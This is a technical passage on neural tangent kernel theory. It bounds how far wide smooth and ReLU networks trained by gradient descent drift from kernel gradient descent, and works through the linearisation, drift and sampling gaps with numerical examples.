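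L(θ(k+1)) ≤ L(θ(k)) − η(1 − ηβ/2)|∇L(θ(k))|² ≤ L(θ(k)) − (η/2)|∇L(θ(k))|².

The loss after k + 1 steps is again at most 1/2, so the same argument covers the next step.

Adding up the descent inequality over T steps shows that the sum of the squared gradient lengths is at most 2L(θ(0))/η. The distance from the start is at most the length of the path, which is η times the sum of the gradient lengths. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Hence

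R ≤ η · √T · √(2L(θ(0))/η) = √(2ηT·L(θ(0))),

and R² ≤ ηT because the initial loss is at most 1/2. Training has a limited amount of loss to use up, and the path is longest when every step uses the same amount. The other two bounds follow from the Taylor bounds with H = B/√m and R = √(ηT).

For tanh, A is 1 and B is 4/(3√3), about 0.77. With m = 10,000, the theorem allows step sizes up to 0.98. After an effective training time of ηT = 25, the full weight vector has moved a distance of at most 5, so the root-mean-square movement per neuron is at most 5/√10,000 = 0.05. A neuron's starting weights have length about √d, or 3.2 in ten dimensions. At any input on the sphere, the network differs from its linearisation by at most 0.096, and its gradient differs from its starting value by at most 0.039. An entry of the tangent kernel therefore changes by at most 2AB√(ηT/m), about 0.077, while the limiting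 kernel's diagonal entries are about 0.46.

The output bound grows in proportion to ηT and falls as 1/√m, so training four times as long takes sixteen times the width to keep the same bound. At ηT = 100, keeping the gap below 0.1 takes about 148,000 neurons by this bound.

### How pessimistic the two-layer bound is

Both parts of the bound are worst-case estimates. When a tanh network of width 10,000 is trained to convergence on a single example with label 1, the squared movement of its weights levels off at 1/0.46, about 2.15, but the bound ηT keeps growing for as long as training runs.

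Even at the true radius, Taylor's theorem overstates the error. With R² = 2.15, its bound on the gap is 0.008, but expanding the training dynamics to the next order gives a gap below 0.0001 at the training input. The gap is smaller because gradient descent moves the two neurons in each symmetric pair by nearly the same amount in opposite directions. The quadratic terms of the Taylor expansion depend on the square of the movement, so they are nearly equal for the two neurons. The neurons' opposite output signs cancel these terms, leaving a remainder of order 1/m instead of 1/√m. Taylor's bound is larger because it has to hold for every direction in which the weights could move, including those gradient descent never takes.

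The formula for ∇²L has a further use. The matrix built from products of gradients has no negative eigenvalue, so the most negative eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is at least −B√(2L)/√m. The loss is then nearly convex, even though the network is nonlinear in its weights. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, build on this property for the same network and loss, and they never compare the network with a kernel predictor. For widths above order (ηT)⁵, they show that the training loss after T steps is at most the minimum over all weights θ of

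L(θ) + C|θ − θ(0)|²/(ηT),

where C is a constant. If some weights near the start fit the data perfectly, gradient descent therefore reaches a low loss quickly. The result holds for any starting weights, random or not. Its width condition rules out training forever on a fixed dataset, which Richards and Kuzborskij note as a limitation.

### Why width reduces the curvature

It is common to say that wide networks behave linearly because their weights barely move. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that this explanation is wrong. Single weights do move by only about 1/√m, but the weight vector as a whole has to move a distance that does not shrink with width, since

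|θ(T) − θ(0)| ≥ |y − f₀(x)| / sup|∇f(x)|

for any example (x, y) that the network fits. For the tanh network above, fitting a label of 1 takes a total movement of at least 1 at every width. The Taylor remainder depends on this total distance, so the small movement of single weights cannot account for near-linearity. Instead, the curvature must shrink.

Their explanation compares the Euclidean length of a vector with its largest entry. The vector's entries are the derivatives of the output with respect to each neuron's activation, aᵣ/√m for neuron r. Its length is 1, but its largest entry is only 1/√m. The gradient combines the contributions of all neurons, so its size follows the length. The Hessian of a two-layer network is block-diagonal, so its size follows the largest entry. Widening the network spreads the output's dependence over more neurons, which shrinks the Hessian but not the gradient.

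A network can be far from linear even when its weights barely move. Applying a nonlinear function φ to the output f of a wide network can leave the starting weights the same and the weight changes just as small, but it adds the term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ to the Hessian, and this term does not shrink with width. It also multiplies the tangent kernel by φ′(f) at each of its two inputs. If φ is tanh, the initial output is zero and training fits a label of 0.8, then φ′ falls from 1 to 0.36 at that input, and the kernel's diagonal entry drops to 13 percent of its initial value, however wide the network is. Liu and colleagues also show that a single narrow layer inside an otherwise wide network generally destroys near-linearity.

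For deep networks with a linear output layer and smooth activations, the Hessian norm is provably of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, inside a ball of any fixed radius around the random initial weights, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. This result covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones. Rescaling a model's output can also keep the model close to its linearisation, through a different mechanism that works at any width.

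### Deep smooth networks

A fixed radius is enough when training stops after a fixed time. If the radius R grows with ηT, a proof also requires knowing how the Hessian depends on R. Zhou and colleagues work out this dependence for deep networks whose activation is bounded and has two bounded derivatives. They train all hidden weights and keep the output weights fixed.

The proof tracks how a change in the weights passes through the layers. Each m-by-m matrix of initial weights has operator norm of order √m, so a change of norm R in such a matrix is a relative change of order R/√m, and the layer's output changes by the same order. Each layer the change passes through multiplies it by at most a constant C, which gives a factor of at most C^L after L layers.

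The backward signals, the derivatives of the output with respect to each layer, are harder to control because they contain σ′ at every neuron. If every neuron's input shifts by about R/√m, the vector of the m values of σ′ changes by a length of order R, regardless of width. The change in the backward signal is still small because, as with two layers, no single output weight is larger than about √(log m), even though the vector of output weights has length of order √m. Multiplying the changes in σ′ by the output weights and the factor 1/√m gives a change in the backward signal of order R√(log m)/√m.

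The lower layers add another factor of R. Because of the pairing in the last hidden layer, their backward signals start at zero and grow to a length of order R during training. Changes in σ′ at the lower layers multiply signals of that size. The resulting bound, which holds for all inputs on the sphere and all weights within distance R at once, is

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ C^L (R + 1) √(log(m/δ)/m),

with high probability over the initialisation. It requires a width of at least order R².

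The circularity is worse here than in the two-layer case, because the Hessian bound itself holds only near the starting weights. A proof needs to know that the weights stay near the start in order to bound the Hessian, and it needs the Hessian bound to show that they stay there. Zhou and colleagues fix the radius in advance at 2√(ηT) and prove two statements together by induction over k ≤ T: the squared movement is at most 4ηk, and the loss has not risen. At each step the earlier iterates lie inside the ball, so the Hessian bound applies to them. Near-convexity of the loss then gives

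|θ(k+1) − θ(0)|² ≤ |θ(k) − θ(0)|² + η + 2ηε,

where ε is at most C^L(ηT)^(3/2)·√(log(m/δ)/m). If the network is wide enough that ε ≤ 1, each step adds at most 3η to the squared movement, which stays within the allowance of 4η per step. The next iterate then lies inside the ball as well, and the Hessian bound shows that the loss does not rise on the way there.

The theorem requires a width of at least C^L·d(ηT)³·log(m/δ) because of the condition ε ≤ 1. For ηT = 25 in ten dimensions and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.8 million neurons per layer, even with every unspecified constant set to one. The step size must also be below C^(−L), so a deeper network needs more steps to reach the same effective training time.

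Inserting R = 2√(ηT) into Taylor's theorem gives the linearisation error. Its square is at most

C^L (ηT)³ log(m/δ)/m

at every input on the sphere. For two layers the corresponding square is B²(ηT)²/(4m). The additional factor ηT comes from the R + 1 in the Hessian bound. To keep the guaranteed error fixed when the training time doubles, a two-layer network needs four times the width and a deep one eight times.

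### ReLU networks and neurons that switch

None of these Hessian bounds apply to the ReLU. Its second derivative is zero on either side of the kink and undefined at it, so for a given input the network is exactly linear in a neuron's weights until that neuron switches on or off. The neuron's part of the gradient then jumps. Richards and Kuzborskij name this as the obstacle to extending their analysis, which relies on the smallest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, to the ReLU. Proofs for the ReLU instead work by counting the neurons that switch.

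For a two-layer network under gradient flow, the expected fraction of neurons that switch at an input x by time t is at most 0.8t/√m. The loss does not rise, so the mean absolute error stays at most 1 and each neuron's weights move at a speed of at most 1/√m. By time t, no neuron has moved further than ρ = t/√m. A neuron can therefore switch at x only if its initial value wᵣ·x was within ρ of zero. That initial value has a standard normal distribution, whose density is at most 0.4, so the probability that it lies in this range is at most 0.8ρ = 0.8t/√m.

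With the earlier values m = 10,000 and t = 25, ρ is 0.25 and up to a fifth of the neurons may have switched. Each switched neuron adds 1/m to the squared length of the gradient change at x, so the length of that change is at most √0.2, or about 0.45. The initial gradient has length about 0.71. For tanh, the bound on the gradient change was 0.039.

The dependence on width is also worse than for a smooth activation. The fraction of switched neurons falls as 1/√m, and the gradient change falls as the square root of that fraction, m^(−1/4). Reducing the gradient change tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times the width, compared with 100 times for a smooth activation.

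Neurons that switch affect the output less than the gradient. Each one contributes an error of at most (ρ − |wᵣ(0)·x|)/√m, because the ReLU is continuous and a neuron starting near the kink contributes little on either side. Averaging over the random start bounds the expected linearisation error at x by 0.4t²/√m. This bound shrinks with width at the same rate as the bound for smooth activations, but it grows with the square of the training time. For m = 10,000 and t = 25 it is 2.5, which is useless for labels between −1 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 6.25 million neurons, compared with about 9,300 for tanh.

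Bounding only the total movement R, and not the movement of each neuron, gives a slower rate, because all the movement could go to the neurons closest to switching. About 0.8τm neurons start within τ of zero, and moving each of them by τ takes a total squared distance of 0.8τ³m. This total can be at most R², so in the worst case τ is of order (R²/m)^(1/3). The switched fraction is then of the same order, and the gradient change is of order R^(1/3)·m^(−1/6). The power m^(−1/6) also appears in Xu and Zhu's uniform bound for the kernel of deep ReLU networks.

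Switching also determines the width that many theorems about fitting the training data require. Their proofs use λ0 > 0 to show that the errors decay exponentially, which limits each neuron's movement to 2n/(λ0√m) throughout training. The kernel matrix changes by at most about n times the switched fraction, and this change must stay below a constant multiple of λ0. Solving for m gives a width of order n⁴/λ0⁴.

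Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, compare the widths that such proofs require. The required width is n⁶/λ0⁴ in Du and colleagues' proof, n⁴/λ0⁴ in Song and Yang's, and n²/λ0² in the paper's own. All three use the plain-sum loss, but converting to the averaged loss changes only the step size. For 16 inputs and λ0 = 0.05, going from n⁴/λ0⁴ to n²/λ0² reduces the required width from about 10 billion neurons to about 100,000, ignoring constants.

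The improvement relies on symmetric initialisation, which Munteanu and colleagues call coupled initialisation. Because the initial output is exactly zero, they can drop the factor 1/√m from the network without making the starting output large. Each neuron then affects the output √m times as strongly, so a movement of order n/(λ0m) per neuron is enough to fit the data. Repeating the switching count with this smaller movement gives a required width of order n²/λ0². The gain comes from the larger output scale, so it does not carry over to a network that keeps the factor 1/√m.

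### How the target affects the movement radius

The bound R ≤ √(ηT) holds for any labels in [−1, 1], including pure noise. For easier targets the weights stop sooner. The linearised network shows why, because its weight movement has an exact formula. Let sⱼ and vⱼ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of G/n, where G is now the matrix of the initial kernel. Training the linearised network for T steps moves its weights by a squared distance of

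Σⱼ (1 − (1 − ηsⱼ)^T)² (vⱼ·y)² / (n sⱼ).

This is also the squared norm of the predictor in the kernel's function space. The weights must move far to fit a component of the labels along a direction with small sⱼ, because moving them changes the network's output only weakly in that direction.

When the step size is small, each term is at most 0.41ηT times (vⱼ·y)²/n, and it reaches this maximum when sⱼ is about 1.26/(ηT). So for the labels that move the weights most in a given training time, the general bound √(ηT) is too large by a factor of at most 1.6. If the labels instead lie mostly along directions with large eigenvalues, the movement levels off early.

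Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, prove this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, symmetric initialisation and all weights trainable. A target has smoothness r if its coefficients in the eigenfunctions of the limiting kernel have a finite sum of squares after each is divided by its eigenvalue to the power r. Setting r = 0 allows every square-integrable function, and r = 1/2 gives the kernel's own function space. If label noise is ignored, the formula above gives a weight movement of order (ηT)^(1/2−r) when r is below 1/2 and a bounded movement when r is at least 1/2.

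The theorem's bounds match this up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that training stops at T = n^(1/(2r+b)), where b lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the kernel's eigenvalues decay faster, and that 2r + b exceeds 1. If r is at least 1/2, the weights stay within 160·log T of their starting values. If r is at most 1/2, they stay within a constant times T^(1/2−r)·log T. The labels may be noisy, and training stops early enough to keep the noise's contribution within the same bounds.

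| Setting | Movement radius | Sufficient width, up to logarithms and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, smooth σ, hidden weights trained, any labels in [−1, 1] | √(ηT) | no minimum |
| Deep, bounded smooth σ, any labels in [−1, 1] | 2√(ηT) | C^L·d(ηT)³ |
| Two layers, all weights trained, r ≤ 1/2 | T^(1/2−r)·log T | d⁵T^(3−4r) |
| Two layers, all weights trained, r ≥ 1/2 | log T | d⁵T^(2r) |

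For rough targets, the width required by the analysis falls from order T³ near r = 0 to order T at r = 1/2. The width for deep networks with arbitrary labels also grows as T³. Above r = 1/2, the required width rises again because the later stages of the analysis require a smaller error when the target is smoother.

Nguyen and Mücke also use induction over the steps. They split the weights' movement into several contributions, three of which arise because the network is not linear: the drift of the gradients multiplied by the prediction error, the same drift multiplied by the label noise, and the Taylor remainder. The induction hypothesis is that the weights have stayed within a radius R so far. Each of the three contributions shrinks as the width grows, so a wide enough network keeps each below R/5, leaving the rest of R for the contributions a linear model would also have.

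Training the output weights increases the linearisation error. An output weight can grow by as much as R, and the curvature from its neuron grows with it, so the Taylor remainder is of order R³/√m instead of R²/√m. The extra factor of R matters little when R is of order log T, but when R = √(ηT) the remainder is of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m, as in a deep network.

The logarithmic bound's large constants limit its practical use. The theorem requires a step size below 1/4, and even at 1/4, 160·log T is smaller than √(ηT) only after about 30 million steps. At 10,000 steps, the values are about 1,470 and 50. The logarithmic bound therefore shows how the movement grows, but the simpler bound is tighter for most training runs.

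Zhou and colleagues measured the movement in networks with 64 to 512 neurons per hidden layer, trained on a polynomial target with inputs on the unit sphere in five dimensions. After a short initial phase, the squared distance from the starting weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of epochs, which is consistent with the bound 4ηk. Wider networks moved less, although the bound does not depend on width. The linear growth is only weak evidence that the bound is tight, because the formula for the linearised network also predicts growth while some directions remain unfitted, and a plateau once they are fitted.

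## From near-linearity to a bound on the gap between predictors

Comparing a trained network with kernel gradient descent on the limiting kernel requires three bounds, and a bound on the linearisation error is only the first.

Take a symmetric start, so that every predictor begins at zero. Let fₖ be the network after k steps and hₖ(x) = ∇f₀(x)·(θ(k) − θ(0)) its linearisation. Let pₖ be kernel gradient descent with K^m and gₖ kernel gradient descent with K, both on the same data with the same step size. By the triangle inequality,

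‖f_T − g_T‖ ≤ ‖f_T − h_T‖ + ‖h_T − p_T‖ + ‖p_T − g_T‖,

where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over the data distribution. The three terms on the right are the linearisation gap, the drift gap and the sampling gap. The linearisation gap follows from the curvature bounds: its square is at most C^L(ηT)³·log(m/δ)/m for a deep smooth network and B²(ηT)²/(4m) for the two-layer one.

### The drift gap

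At step k, gradient descent moves the weights by −(η/n) Σᵢ (fₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇fₖ(xᵢ). The inner product of this move with ∇f₀(x) is the change in hₖ(x). If ∇fₖ equalled ∇f₀ and fₖ equalled hₖ, the change would be exactly one step of kernel gradient descent with K^m. Neither holds, so each step adds an error εₖ:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ − (η/n) Σᵢ (hₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K^m(xᵢ, ·) + εₖ.

Subtracting the two sides shows that εₖ(x) = vₖ·∇f₀(x), with

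vₖ = (η/n) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ))(∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f₀(xᵢ)) + (hₖ(xᵢ) − fₖ(xᵢ))∇f₀(xᵢ)].

The first product contains the drift of the gradients, and the second contains the linearisation error. The previous section bounded both. In the function space of K^m, a function of the form v·∇f₀(x) has norm at most |v|, so the norm of εₖ is at most |vₖ|.

For the two-layer network, the mean absolute training error is at most 1, the gradients drift by at most B√(ηk/m), the linearisation error is at most Bηk/(2√m) and |∇f₀| is at most A. The norm of εₖ is therefore at most ηE, with

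E = (B/√m)(√(ηT) + AηT/2).

For deep networks, Zhou and colleagues obtain E = C^L(ηT)^(3/2)·√(log(m/δ)/m) in the same way. In both cases, the linearisation error contributes more once ηT is large.

Now let Dₖ = hₖ − pₖ. The labels cancel, which leaves

Unrolling the recursion Dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηS)Dₖ + εₖ gives D_T = Σ_q (I − ηS)^q ε_(T−1−q), where q runs from 0 to T − 1.

Here S maps a function u to (1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢ)K^m(xᵢ, ·), and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of G^m/n. If η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, no power of I − ηS increases a function's norm, and the norm of D_T is at most T·ηE. At any input x, |D_T(x)| is at most |∇f₀(x)| times that norm. For a deep network, this crude sum gives a uniform bound of order (ηT)^(5/2)/√m.

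A sharper sum is available for the root-mean-square size on the training inputs. Consider an error added q steps before the end, along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s. It has since shrunk by the factor (1 − ηs)^q, and its root-mean-square size on the training inputs is √s times its norm. Errors in directions with large s fade quickly, and errors in directions with small s persist but barely affect the outputs. For every s between 0 and 1/η,

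√s·(1 − ηs)^q ≤ 1/√(η(1 + 2q)).

Summing the right-hand side over q gives at most √(2T/η). The root-mean-square size of D_T on the training inputs is therefore at most √(2ηT)·E, whereas the crude sum would give a bound of order ηT·E.

For the earlier tanh network with m = 10,000 and ηT = 25, this bound is 0.95, about ten times the bound of 0.096 on the linearisation gap. That is nearly useless for labels between −1 and 1. The bound is so large because it adds up the small errors from every training step and has to allow for all of them pointing the same way.

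### From the training inputs to new inputs

A function can be small at n training inputs and large between them, but only if its norm is large. Zhou and colleagues make this quantitative with a known concentration inequality for sample covariances. If λ is at least of order C^L·log(n/δ)/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every function u in the space of K^m satisfies

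‖u‖² + λ|u|² ≤ 2·(average of u² over the training inputs) + 2λ|u|²,

where |u| is the norm in that space. Apply this to D_T with λ = 1/(ηT). The training average is at most 2ηT·E² and the norm is at most ηT·E, so the right-hand side is at most 6ηT·E². The drift gap is then at most √(6ηT)·E, and for a deep network its square is at most

C^L(ηT)⁴·log(m/δ)/m.

For two layers the same calculation gives order (ηT)³/m.

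The choice λ = 1/(ηT) requires ηT to be at most n/(C^L·log(n/δ)). With a thousand training examples, δ = 0.05 and the constants set to one, this limits ηT to about 101. No other step of the argument limits the training time in terms of the sample size. The crude sum avoids this limit and bounds the gap at every input at once, but it raises the power of ηT in the bound on the squared gap from four to five.

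Nguyen and Mücke derive the same recursion for two-layer networks. They treat the prediction error and the label noise separately, so they can use the fact that the error shrinks during training and the noise partly averages out over the sample, giving an extra factor of 1/√n. Zhou and colleagues use only the bound of 1 on the mean absolute error. Their estimate is looser, but it needs no assumption about the target.

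### The sampling gap

The remaining comparison is between two predictors produced by the same algorithm on the same data, one using the kernel K^m and the other using K, so it no longer involves a neural network. The goal is to bound how much a small difference between the kernels can change the predictions.

Suppose that K^m and K differ by at most Δ at every pair of inputs, that neither exceeds κ, and that η ≤ 1/κ. Let dₖ be the vector of differences pₖ(xᵢ) − gₖ(xᵢ) on the training inputs, and rₖ the vector of residuals gₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Subtracting one update from the other gives

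dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηG^m/n)dₖ − (η/n)(G^m − G)rₖ.

The eigenvalues of G^m lie between 0 and κn, so multiplying by I − ηG^m/n does not lengthen dₖ. The same holds for I − ηG/n. Since rₖ = −(I − ηG/n)^k y and the labels lie in [−1, 1], rₖ has length at most √n at every step. Finally, the entries of G^m − G are at most Δ in size, so its operator norm is at most nΔ. Together these give

|dₖ₊₁| ≤ |dₖ| + ηΔ√n, and therefore |dₖ| ≤ ηkΔ√n.

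So after T steps the residuals of the two methods differ by at most ηT·Δ in root-mean-square.

At an arbitrary input x, the difference between the predictions changes in one step by

−(η/n) Σᵢ [K^m(xᵢ, x)(pₖ(xᵢ) − gₖ(xᵢ)) + (K^m(xᵢ, x) − K(xᵢ, x))(gₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first product contributes at most η·κ·ηkΔ and the second at most ηΔ. Adding up the steps gives

|p_T(x) − g_T(x)| ≤ Δ·(ηT + κ(ηT)²/2).

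One factor of ηT comes from the time the residuals have had to diverge, and the other from the time the algorithm has spent fitting those slightly wrong residuals. Zhou and colleagues state the result as 3κ(ηT)²Δ, for κ and ηT at least 1.

The bound ηT·Δ is loose for the earlier draw of eight ReLU neurons. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the initial and limiting kernel matrices differ by at most 0.125 in any entry. Suppose both labels are 1 and training runs for time t = 3. The limiting kernel leaves an error of 0.368 at both inputs, and the initial kernel leaves 0.367 and 0.286. The root-mean-square difference is 0.058, while the bound is 0.375. The bound is about six times the actual difference because it is derived as if the errors never shrank and every kernel entry differed by the maximum amount.

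A similar bound holds for kernel ridge regression, which provides a useful check because its solution involves no gradient steps. With penalty λ, the two ridge predictors differ by at most Δ/λ + κΔ/λ², and substituting 1/(ηT) for λ recovers the gradient descent bound up to the factor 1/2. For other smooth losses, *Total stability of kernel methods* (2017) also proves that the gap between two regularised predictors is at most proportional to the largest kernel difference, provided the penalty exceeds a threshold that depends on the loss and the size of the kernels. Long training corresponds to a small penalty, so the step-by-step argument is more useful here.

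It remains to insert the kernel error at initialisation. For bounded smooth activations, Δ is at most of order C^L·√(d·log²(m)/m), so the square of the sampling gap is at most

C^L·d(ηT)⁴·log²(m)/m.

In the tanh example, the standard deviation of one diagonal entry of K^m at width 10,000 is about 0.005, and both kernels stay below about 0.5. If Δ is 0.01, the bound on the sampling gap is 1.8, larger than the bounds on the other two gaps combined. Most of the total bound in this example therefore comes from the finite sample of neurons, whose effect the stability bound multiplies by 181, rather than from the network's nonlinearity.

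### The combined theorem

Adding the three gaps gives Theorem 3 of Zhou and colleagues. It holds under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, with L hidden layers of m neurons each, m even and no bias terms.
- The n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions and labels in [−1, 1].
- The activation σ is twice continuously differentiable, and σ, σ′ and σ″ are all bounded.
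- All weights start as standard normal draws, with symmetric initialisation in the last hidden layer, and the output weights stay at their starting values.
- Gradient descent uses the full dataset and the mean squared loss, with a constant step size of at most C^(−L).
- The effective training time ηT lies between 1 and n/(C^L·log(n/δ)).
- The width m is at least of order C^L·d(ηT)⁴·log²(m/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ − L²·exp(−C·log²(m)) over the initialisation and the training sample,

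‖f_T − g_T‖² ≤ C^L·d(ηT)⁴·log²(m)/m,

up to an absolute constant. C depends only on the activation and may take a different value at each appearance.

The width condition has the same form as the bound and makes its right-hand side smaller than about 1, so the theorem starts to apply at roughly the width where the bound becomes informative. With the constants set to one, ηT = 25, ten dimensions and δ = 0.05, the minimum width is about 2.4 billion neurons per layer. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square gap of 0.1 takes about 270 billion. These widths are impractical, so the theorem is useful for showing how the bound depends on m and ηT.

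| Gap | Deep smooth network, squared | Two-layer smooth network, squared |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation: f_T against h_T | C^L(ηT)³·log(m/δ)/m | (ηT)²/m |
| Drift: h_T against p_T | C^L(ηT)⁴·log(m/δ)/m | (ηT)³/m |
| Sampling: p_T against g_T | C^L·d(ηT)⁴·log²(m)/m | d(ηT)⁴/m, up to logarithms |

In the two-layer case, only the sampling gap has exponent 4, so a better stability bound for kernel gradient descent would improve the whole result. In the deep case, the drift gap has the same exponent, so a better stability bound alone would remove the factor d from the leading power of ηT but would not change the exponent.

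The factor d comes entirely from the sampling gap, because the kernel bound has to hold at every pair of points on the sphere. To predict at one new input, the stability argument needs to bound the kernel difference only among the n training inputs and between them and the new input. For a two-layer network, applying Hoeffding's inequality over these roughly n² pairs replaces the factor d·log²(m) with log(n/δ). The resulting guarantee covers one input at a time, like the one Arora and colleagues proved.

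### Doing without the smallest eigenvalue

The argument does not invert the kernel matrix, so the theorem holds even if λ0 is zero, but in that case earlier errors are only known not to grow. If λ0 is positive, each step multiplies earlier errors by at most 1 − ηλ0/n. The sum of these shrinking factors over all steps is at most n/(ηλ0), however long training runs, so n/λ0 can replace ηT in the bound on the residuals.

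This replacement helps only late in training. In the earlier example with 16 inputs and λ0 = 0.05, n/λ0 is 320, so the version with ηT is smaller until the effective training time reaches 320. The eigenvalue also tends to shrink as the inputs get closer together, which makes n/λ0 grow faster than n.

Proofs that do use λ0 can give very large bounds. Chen and colleagues, whose results cover all training times, bound the limiting predictor's value at a new input by the product of the norms of the kernel vector, the inverse kernel matrix and the starting residuals. This product is of order n/λ0, or 320 in the example, although the labels are at most 1. Their residuals start at f₀ − y rather than −y because their network starts from a random function. The uniform approximation for ReLU networks in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* also relies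 on λ0, even though its network starts at zero.

*Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2020) directly compares a two-layer ReLU network, trained with a penalty on the squared weights, to ridge regression on the limiting kernel. With fixed output weights, the network's output is proportional to the overall scale of its hidden weights, so the penalty shrinks every prediction at the same rate λ as in kernel ridge regression and does not complicate the comparison.

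The width their proof requires grows quickly as λ0 shrinks. It is of order n⁴d/(λ0⁴ε) for the training predictions to come within ε of the ridge solution, and n¹⁰d/(ε⁶λ0¹⁰) for the prediction at a new input. With 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, λ0 = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, these widths are about 8 × 10¹¹ and 9 × 10³¹ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The penalty must also be at most of order 1/√m on the plain-sum loss, or 1/(n√m) on the averaged loss, so it becomes negligible at these widths.

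### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's assumptions on σ come from the curvature and kernel bounds, and they exclude the ReLU, the GeLU and the softplus. The bound on σ itself keeps the signal in each layer bounded at every input, including after the weights have changed. Nguyen and Mücke assume only bounded derivatives and also train the output weights, but their analysis covers only networks with a single hidden layer.

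The proof also relies on the squared loss, whose derivative is linear in the prediction. The labels therefore cancel when one update is subtracted from the other, and the same operator I − ηS acts on the difference at every step. With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the operator would depend on the current predictions, and handling the sum would require a new argument. The result also does not cover convolutional and residual networks, although their curvature is known to shrink with width at a fixed radius. Zhou and colleagues list these architectures, and a better dependence on depth, as future work.

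With two or more hidden layers, the limiting kernel in the theorem is the last-layer kernel, which is what remains when the neurons are paired, rather than the deep tangent kernel of Jacot and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues prove that every layer's kernel concentrates under ordinary random initialization, but their coupling theorem does not extend to that case. The network then also starts from a random function, which the comparison would have to include.

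### Proofs that stop earlier

Many results on wide networks do not make the last comparison. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (2023) relies on a bound on the gap between the network and its linearisation, like the one Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved. It extends its kernel regression results to networks by matching training for time t with a ridge penalty of 1/t and then letting the width go to infinity.

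Nguyen and Mücke compare the network with kernel gradient descent on its initial kernel, K^m, rather than on K. They bound the distance from the network to the target function by the linearisation gap, the drift gap and ‖p_T − target‖. For the last term they use earlier results on random features, which show that kernel gradient descent learns the target about as well with K^m as with K. They need K^m only to be good enough for learning, which is a much weaker condition than being close to K at every pair of inputs.

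If the target lies just inside the kernel's function space (r = 1/2) and the step size is constant, their condition requires a width of order d⁵T to bring the squared error down to order 1/T. Bringing the squared gap in Theorem 3 down to 1/T requires a width of order dT⁵. For ten dimensions and T = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first width is 10⁷ neurons and the second is 10¹¹.

The two routes, however, support different conclusions about two networks trained with the same architecture and data but different random starts. Theorem 3 implies that both networks are close to the same function g_T, so they are within twice the bound of each other. A comparison with the initial kernel gives each network its own reference predictor, so showing that the networks are close to each other also requires showing that the two reference predictors agree. Nguyen and Mücke's bound implies that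 both networks are close to the target, but only if the target satisfies their smoothness assumption and training stops at the right time.

The direct route is also easier to extend to many layers. The theory of random features assumes independent neurons, but neurons in a deep network share the random weights of the layers below, so the existing results on learning with K^m do not apply. Comparing p_T with g_T requires only the size of K^m − K, even when the neurons are dependent.

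Other proofs establish convergence to the limiting kernel without giving a rate. For two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, show that the gap becomes arbitrarily small at all inputs and all training times once the width is large enough. They note that most earlier work on generalisation had assumed the corresponding convergence of the risk without proof. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) extends the uniform result to networks with several hidden layers. Both results cover the ReLU and unlimited training time, which Theorem 3 does not, but Theorem 3 gives an explicit dependence on the width and the training time.

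## How the gap depends on training time

The bounds so far grow as a power of the effective training time, up to (ηT)⁴/m for the squared gap of a deep network, so they all become useless if training runs long enough. The true gap often behaves differently, and at the training inputs it can rise to a peak and then shrink to zero.

### One training example

Suppose there is a single training example with label 1, and two kernels that take the values κ and κ + Δ at its input. Kernel gradient descent from zero multiplies the error by 1 − ηκ at each step with one kernel and by 1 − η(κ + Δ) with the other. After k steps the two predictions at the training input differ by

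(1 − ηκ)^k − (1 − η(κ + Δ))^k.

For κ = 0.5, Δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the gap is about 0.036 at step 20 and 0.002 at step 100. The general stability bound on the training inputs, ηkΔ, is 0.1 and 0.5 at those steps. The bound is close to the actual gap only in the first few steps, before the errors have decayed.

When the steps are small, the gap at time t = ηk is about Δ·t·e^(−κt). It is largest at t = 1/κ, where it equals Δ/(eκ), or 0.037 in the example.

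At any other input, the gap does not close, however long training runs. If both kernels take the value 0.3 between the training input and a new input x, the predictions at x approach 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.3/0.55 = 0.545, which differ by 0.055.

With n examples, the gap rises and falls in the same way along each eigenvector of G/n. If the eigenvalue is s and the kernel error shifts it by Δ, the gap peaks near Δ/(es) at about time 1/s. In the earlier example with 16 inputs and λ0 = 0.05, the slowest direction has s = 0.003. A shift of 0.001 there produces a gap of about 0.1 near time 280, while the same shift in a direction with s = 0.5 produces a gap below 0.001. If the shift cancels the eigenvalue, one predictor never fits that direction and the gap never closes.

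### A kernel that changes during training

The tangent kernel of a network is not fixed, so the calculation needs a version in which the kernel moves. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, give one as a short lemma. Let r(t) be the vector of errors on the training inputs under gradient flow, and H(t) the tangent kernel matrix divided by n. For any symmetric matrix M without negative eigenvalues,

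r(t) = e^(−Mt) r(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−M(t−τ)) (M − H(τ)) r(τ) dτ.

To check it, differentiate e^(−M(t−τ)) r(τ) with respect to τ, use dr/dτ = −H(τ)r(τ), and integrate from 0 to t.

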